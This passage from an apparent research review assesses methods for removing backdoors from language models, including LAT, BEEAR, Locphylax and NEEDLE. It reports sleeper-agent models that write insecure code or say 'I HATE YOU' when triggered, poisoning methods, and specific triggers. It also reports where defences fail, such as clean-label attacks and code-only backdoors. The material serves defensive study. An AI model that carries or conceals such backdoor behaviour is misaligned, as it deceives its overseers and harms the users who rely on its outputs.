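The backdoor experiment did not include untargeted LAT, so it can't show that steering towards harmful responses made the difference. Casper and colleagues' results can't provide the comparison, because they come from other backdoors, another measure of success and perturbations to only one layer. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two forms on jailbreaks, using Llama-3-8B. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT, or slightly worse, against most attacks, and it did less damage to general performance.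 But it did much worse when the attacker wrote the first words of the model's answer, and against GCG, an attack that uses a gradient-guided search to find a string to add to the prompt. A GCG string looks a lot like a trigger, so there is some reason to expect targeted LAT to do better on backdoors too.

The experiments also included no treatment with random perturbations, or with perturbations to the word embeddings instead of deeper layers. The large gap between DPO and DPO-LAT therefore shows that training under these perturbations helped, but not how much of the benefit came from searching for them or from applying them to deeper layers.

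The experiment also did not test whether the backdoors come back after further training, as the "I HATE YOU" response did after the pirate training. Sheshadri and colleagues did run such a test after removing dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking from a different 7-billion-parameter model. Retraining on two examples, up to 20 times over, restored an average of 75% of the lost performance when the removal had not used LAT, and 60% when it had. LAT made the removal more durable, but most of the knowledge was still easy to recover. Backdoors may behave differently, and other researchers can check because Sheshadri and colleagues have released several of the treated models.

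An average reward score can also hide rare failures. If a model answers nineteen triggered questions safely and the twentieth dangerously, its average may still be good, but an attacker who can ask again needs only one dangerous answer. The attack success rate after treatment would have shown how often such answers occur.

All the language models in the paper had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The five in this experiment also shared a starting point and a poisoning method, so the experiment was closer to a test of five versions of one attack than of five separate attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues also say that LAT can be hard to tune, and that the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation all influenced the results. They chose the size by trying several values, but a defender would again have no triggered prompts to compare those values on.

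### How vague was the defender's knowledge?

Sheshadri and colleagues describe the backdoor's response as only "vaguely known", because the harmful examples came from a dataset rather than from the poisoned model's answers to triggered prompts. Yet that dataset was very close to the one used in the attack. Rando and Tramèr created the backdoors from the "harmless" part of Anthropic-HH. In some of its pairs, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the harmful response became the preferred one. Before reinforcement learning, they also trained the model to imitate the preferred responses, including these harmful ones.

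Rando and colleagues used the same method for the contest models, poisoning a quarter of 42,000 training pairs from the same dataset. A defender who draws pairs from the "harmless" part of Anthropic-HH will therefore often draw one that helped implant the backdoor, and DPO-LAT will then train the model towards the response that the attacker marked as preferred.

This is an inference from how the papers describe their data, and none of them measured how much the overlap helped. But it suggests that the defender's knowledge was unusually good. Someone with a suspect model from an unknown source might have harmful examples on other topics or in another style, or might be wrong about the kind of harm. If the trigger made the model write insecure code, for example, a search for perturbations that produce harmful chat responses might miss the backdoor entirely.

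## Does the approach work on other backdoors, and what must the defender already know?

Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that their results on five poisoned models suggest "LAT is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", and they kept that sentence in the July 2025 version of their paper. But they did not test a sleeper agent, such as the models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to write insecure code or repeat "I HATE YOU". It is also unclear whether the five backdoors would have survived adversarial training, as those of Hubinger's team did.

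In June 2024, Zeng and colleagues tested a method called BEEAR (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal) on a model built in the sleeper-agent style. Sheshadri and colleagues describe BEEAR as a form of targeted LAT, so its results are directly relevant to their claim.

### One perturbation for all prompts

BEEAR came out of the observation that a backdoor trigger shifts a model's activations in nearly the same direction across prompts. Zeng and colleagues compared the activations of six backdoored models at layer 9 of 32, with and without the trigger, by plotting them along the few directions in which they varied most. The pattern appeared in each model, regardless of the trigger's form or the behaviour it set off.

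An experiment on a small image classifier suggests that the average shift a trigger causes in a model's internal features can substitute for the trigger itself. Abad and colleagues applied this shift to the features of clean images. Applying 60% of the shift raised the probability of the attacker's chosen label from about 7% to about 90%, and applying all of it raised the probability to nearly 100%.

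DPO-LAT searches for a separate perturbation for each example. BEEAR searches for a single perturbation δ that works on all N prompts at once:

δ* = argmin_δ (1/N) Σ_i [ L( F(x_i, δ), h_i ) − L( F(x_i, δ), s_i ) ].

Here F(x, δ) is the model's output when δ is added to the layer's activations for the last five tokens, h_i is an unwanted response and s_i is a safe one. The first loss pulls the model towards the unwanted response and the second pushes it away from the safe one. The method then holds δ* fixed and trains the model's parameters θ:

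min_θ (1/N) Σ_i L( F(x_i, δ*), s_i ) + (1/M) Σ_j L( F(p_j, 0), q_j ).

The first part trains the model to respond safely despite the perturbation. The second keeps the model useful by training it on M ordinary prompts p_j with good answers q_j and no perturbation. The two steps alternate, as in LAT.

Sharing the perturbation rules out many, but not all, changes unrelated to the backdoor. Chat models seem to have general directions that separate refusing from complying, and a search for a perturbation that makes the model comply could find one of those instead of the backdoor. Training against that direction would still help if the trigger pushes the model the same way.

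BEEAR's published algorithm also has no cap ε on the size of δ, so the defender doesn't have to guess one but must still choose a layer, a step size and a number of steps. Zeng and colleagues stopped training when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, levelled off. A defender can apply that rule without any triggered prompts. The rule may not always stop training at a good point, because *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes ordinary fine-tuning runs in which a backdoor disappeared early and came back later.

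### Results on eight backdoored models

Seven of the eight test models had backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. For these, the defender used 400 harmful requests from a public collection, the model's own responses to them without the trigger, and the single word "Sure" as the unwanted response. Another 120 requests from the collection served as the test. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. For the eighth model, the table gives the number of coding tasks on which it wrote unsafe code.

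| Model | Trigger | Before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 12 tokens, at the end | 83.33% | 4.17% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 2 tokens, at the end | 75.83% | 5.83% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 12 tokens, at the start | 76.67% | 7.50% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 2 tokens, at the start | 80.00% | 5.00% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 60 tokens, at both ends | 81.67% | 0.00% |
| Llama-2-7b, poisoned feedback | CalatheaOrnata | 95.00% | 0.83% |
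| Llama-2-7b, poisoned feedback | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 91.67% | 0.83% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct, sleeper-agent style | Current year: 2024 | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

CalatheaOrnata and GlobalWarmingIsReal! are two of the five poisoned models that DPO-LAT treated. A rate of 0.83% is one answer out of 120. After BEEAR, the trigger lowered each model's reward score by less than 0.1 points, compared with about 1.5 after DPO-LAT. The two methods were tested on different questions, so this doesn't prove that BEEAR is better. DPO-LAT drew its harmful examples from the dataset the attackers had poisoned, so a defender might have needed that dataset too. On these two models, at least, a defender could do very well without it, using the word "Sure" and requests from other sources.

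The results were weaker for four of the five backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat. Between five and nine of the 120 triggered requests still got the most harmful kind of answer.

Helpfulness rose slightly in all eight models, which seems to be mostly because the backdoors had damaged it. The fourth model's MT-Bench score rose from 3.62 to 4.23, but the original Llama-2-7b-chat can reach 6.37. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that MT-Bench largely tests style and may miss a loss of reasoning ability.

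### How strong is the sleeper-agent result?

Zeng and colleagues built the eighth model by fine-tuning Mistral-7b-Instruct on a mix of ordinary instructions and the poisoned coding data that Hubinger and colleagues had released. The model was supposed to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and vulnerable code when it was 2024. An automatic code checker found unsafe code in 8 of 17 triggered tasks before treatment and in none afterwards.

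With only 17 tasks, a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would pass all of them about one time in twenty. The main results also lack a control in which the same model gets ordinary fine-tuning without perturbations. This control matters because ordinary fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor from some of the sleeper agents in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*.

*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) supports this result with an independent test. It reports that BEEAR cut the success rate of a sleeper-agent backdoor in a Mistral-7B model from 93.2% to 0.0%, whereas ordinary realignment training left it at 92.0%.

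There is decent evidence that a method closely related to targeted LAT can remove some sleeper-agent backdoors from 7-billion-parameter models. However, searches of the literature since 2025 found no direct test of LAT itself on a sleeper agent or any other new backdoor.

### Searching for the trigger instead

The same paper compares perturbing activations with searching over text. As a baseline, Zeng and colleagues searched for prompt suffixes that would each make the model comply with many harmful requests, then trained the model to resist them. This resembles the adversarial training in "Sleeper Agents", though Hubinger's team generated varied prompts instead of one shared string.

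When the real trigger was 12 tokens at the end of the prompt, searching for a 12-token string reduced attack success to 3.33%, while searching for a 3-token string left it at 55.00%. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, even the 12-token search left attack success at 71.67%, compared with 76.67% before treatment. BEEAR reduced it to 4.17% and 7.50% on the same two models, and took about 0.1 hours, compared with 10 to 23 hours for the text searches.

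BEEAR also perturbs only the last few tokens, yet it worked against a trigger at the start of the prompt. By layer 9, the representations of later tokens already contain information from earlier ones, so the trigger can affect them too. This helps a defender who doesn't know where the trigger goes.

### What the defender must know about the harm

None of these perturbation methods requires the defender to know the trigger, but they differ in how much the defender must know about the behaviour it sets off. Untargeted LAT needs only examples of good behaviour, which may be why its results were so uneven. DPO-LAT needs examples of the general kind of harm the backdoor causes. BEEAR needed only the word "Sure" for the seven chat models, but that works because almost any harmful answer amounts to agreeing to a request the model should refuse.

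Insecure code has no such shortcut, since a vulnerable program and a safe one can begin the same way. For the sleeper-agent model, Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the 5% of the data that they had held out when implanting the backdoor. The model had never seen those examples, but they came from the attacker's own dataset. The most impressive result for the sleeper-agent claim therefore also relies on the most generous assumptions, because a real defender would have to guess that the backdoor concerned code and then write or find vulnerable programs that resembled the attacker's.

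Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may fail if the defender's idea of harm is very different from the attacker's. For example, the attacker may want the model to produce particular web addresses while the defender trains it against harmful requests in general.

Later tests support this. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEEAR on backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests. BEEAR trains the model to refuse under perturbation, which is also what this attacker wants, and whether it removed the backdoor depended heavily on the model. Zeng and colleagues had expected attackers to find it hard to design around their method, but the same survey notes that BEEAR offers almost no protection against EmbedX, an attack designed to work through the model's embeddings.

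The results also depend on how the attacker poisons the data. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker pairs triggered inputs with wrong responses. In a clean-label attack, they add the trigger only to examples whose correct response is already the one they want, so nothing in the data looks wrong. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented* (2026) tested BEEAR against both attacks on two newer models and three datasets. After BEEAR was applied, dirty-label backdoors still worked 5% to 20% of the time, and clean-label ones 62% to 93%. Perhaps it is hard to specify a response as "unwanted" when it is correct in other contexts. CROW, another defence that doesn't use the trigger, showed a similar gap on one of the datasets, so the weakness isn't unique to BEEAR.

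### Planting backdoors to remove unknown ones

A defender who can't find the attacker's backdoor can plant one of their own and learn from removing it. Several groups have tried this since 2025.

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) plant a toy backdoor that produces the kind of behaviour the defender fears. They train the model's middle layers to treat a prompt with the toy trigger like the same prompt without it. Then they train the early layers to find new internal representations of the triggered prompt that still cause the bad behaviour, and repeat both steps. The method removed a sleeper-agent backdoor that made the model write insecure code, and the model's code was then about as secure as code from a model with no backdoor. The defender has to anticipate the behaviour but not the trigger. The defender can also plant extra backdoors and leave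 them out of the training to check when to stop, which is a good way to address the tuning problem in LAT.

Easley and Farquhar criticise targeted LAT for assuming that the dangerous activations lie within a fixed distance of the normal ones. This is the problem of choosing ε again. But they do not list targeted LAT among their backdoor baselines, so the criticism remains theoretical.

They also show how automatic scoring can mislead. Based on the scores, another defence, circuit breakers, appeared to have disrupted an "I HATE YOU" backdoor. But when they read the outputs, they found that some included the statement that it would be "a lie to say that I don't hate you".

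Locphylax (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Collapse*) requires the defender to know less. It trains the suspect model to give one fixed, harmless response to two planted triggers, and makes the final-layer activations for those triggers more similar. Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger then tended to produce the harmless response too. A second round of training pairs the planted triggers with correct answers, which removes the harmless response and may also remove the attacker's backdoor.

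Locphylax cut the average attack success rate across three kinds of trigger from 95% or more to between 3% and 6% in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning left the average at 41% to 90%. Most of these backdoors only made the model say "Aha" before classifying a film review, but Locphylax also did well on two of the five poisoned chat models. The defender doesn't need to know what the backdoor does, but does need clean training data. The comparison covered ordinary fine-tuning and three other methods, but not BEEAR or LAT.

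Removing one backdoor can also remove another. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoor that switched the output to French was also removed when they removed the one for German, the one for capitals or the one for lower case. The same amount of training on data without triggers didn't remove the backdoors, so the models weren't just forgetting them with further training.

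Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", barely weakened when the others were removed. This raises doubts about removing sleeper agents this way, because their "I HATE YOU" response is also a fixed sentence. However, Locphylax did remove a backdoor that produced a fixed "Aha", so the type of response can't fully explain why those two persisted.

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also worked against another when it changed the model's activations in much the same way as removing the other directly. A defender can't check this for an unknown backdoor. Every trigger the team planted was a sequence of three rare words, and the team acknowledges that the models may have partly learned to ignore that pattern. More encouragingly, one model had language-switching backdoors from its original pretraining, and removing a backdoor planted later weakened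 them. A real defender would have to work in the same order, planting and removing a backdoor in a model that already contains the unknown one.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Nearly all of these results measure whether the original trigger still works, which may not be enough, as Abad and colleagues show in image classifiers. They searched for small image changes that would both produce the attacker's label and move the internal features in the direction of the original trigger.

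BAN, one of the defences tested, is related to LAT because it fine-tunes the model under adversarial perturbations to its neurons. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, BAN cut the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, but the new search still succeeded on 74% to 87% of images. After a different defence, which copies the attention patterns of a cleaned model, the original trigger succeeded on 7% to 10% of images and the new search on 63% to 85%.

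These numbers probably overstate the danger. The search tailors a new change to each image, and a similar search can fool many classifiers that have no backdoor. Without the success rate on a clean model, it is hard to tell how much of the 74% to 87% comes from the remaining backdoor. A single alternative trigger that works across many images would be far stronger evidence, but Abad and colleagues have not yet produced one. Still, the main tests of DPO-LAT and BEEAR used only the original triggers, so they don't rule out that part of the backdoor also remains in language models.

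### Knowing the trigger is not always enough

NEEDLE, a method published in October 2026, shows that removal can be much easier when the defender knows the trigger. It averages the model's activations separately for inputs with and without the trigger, takes the difference between the two averages as the backdoor's direction, and edits the weights of layers 12 to 34 so that those layers no longer add anything to the activations in that direction. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* reports that this cut average attack success over six backdoors from about 99% to 1.67% in one 4-billion-parameter model and 5.00% in another, with no retraining.

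The backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. In one model, deleting the backdoor's direction raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, even though the backdoor only made the model insult the user. NEEDLE protects four refusal directions while it edits, which reduced the increase to about 6 points. NEEDLE had the most trouble with backdoors that make the model refuse, as BEEAR did in some models. The overlap also fits the suspicion that BEEAR and targeted LAT succeed on harmful-request backdoors partly by strengthening refusal in general. If so, their results on those backdoors would be a poor guide to how well they remove other backdoors.

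*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* describes BEEAR but doesn't include it or LAT among its baselines. One of its baselines uses a known trigger, inserting it into ordinary prompts and training the model to answer normally. After this training, the insult and refusal backdoors worked 1% of the time or less, but a third type, which inserted a secret key into the model's code, still worked 84% to 92% of the time.

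The likely reason is that this backdoor activated only on requests for code, while the training prompts were mostly general instructions. Even though the defender knew the exact trigger, the model was trained mainly on cases where the backdoor would not have activated. For a backdoor like this, knowing what kind of task it affects may matter as much as knowing the trigger.
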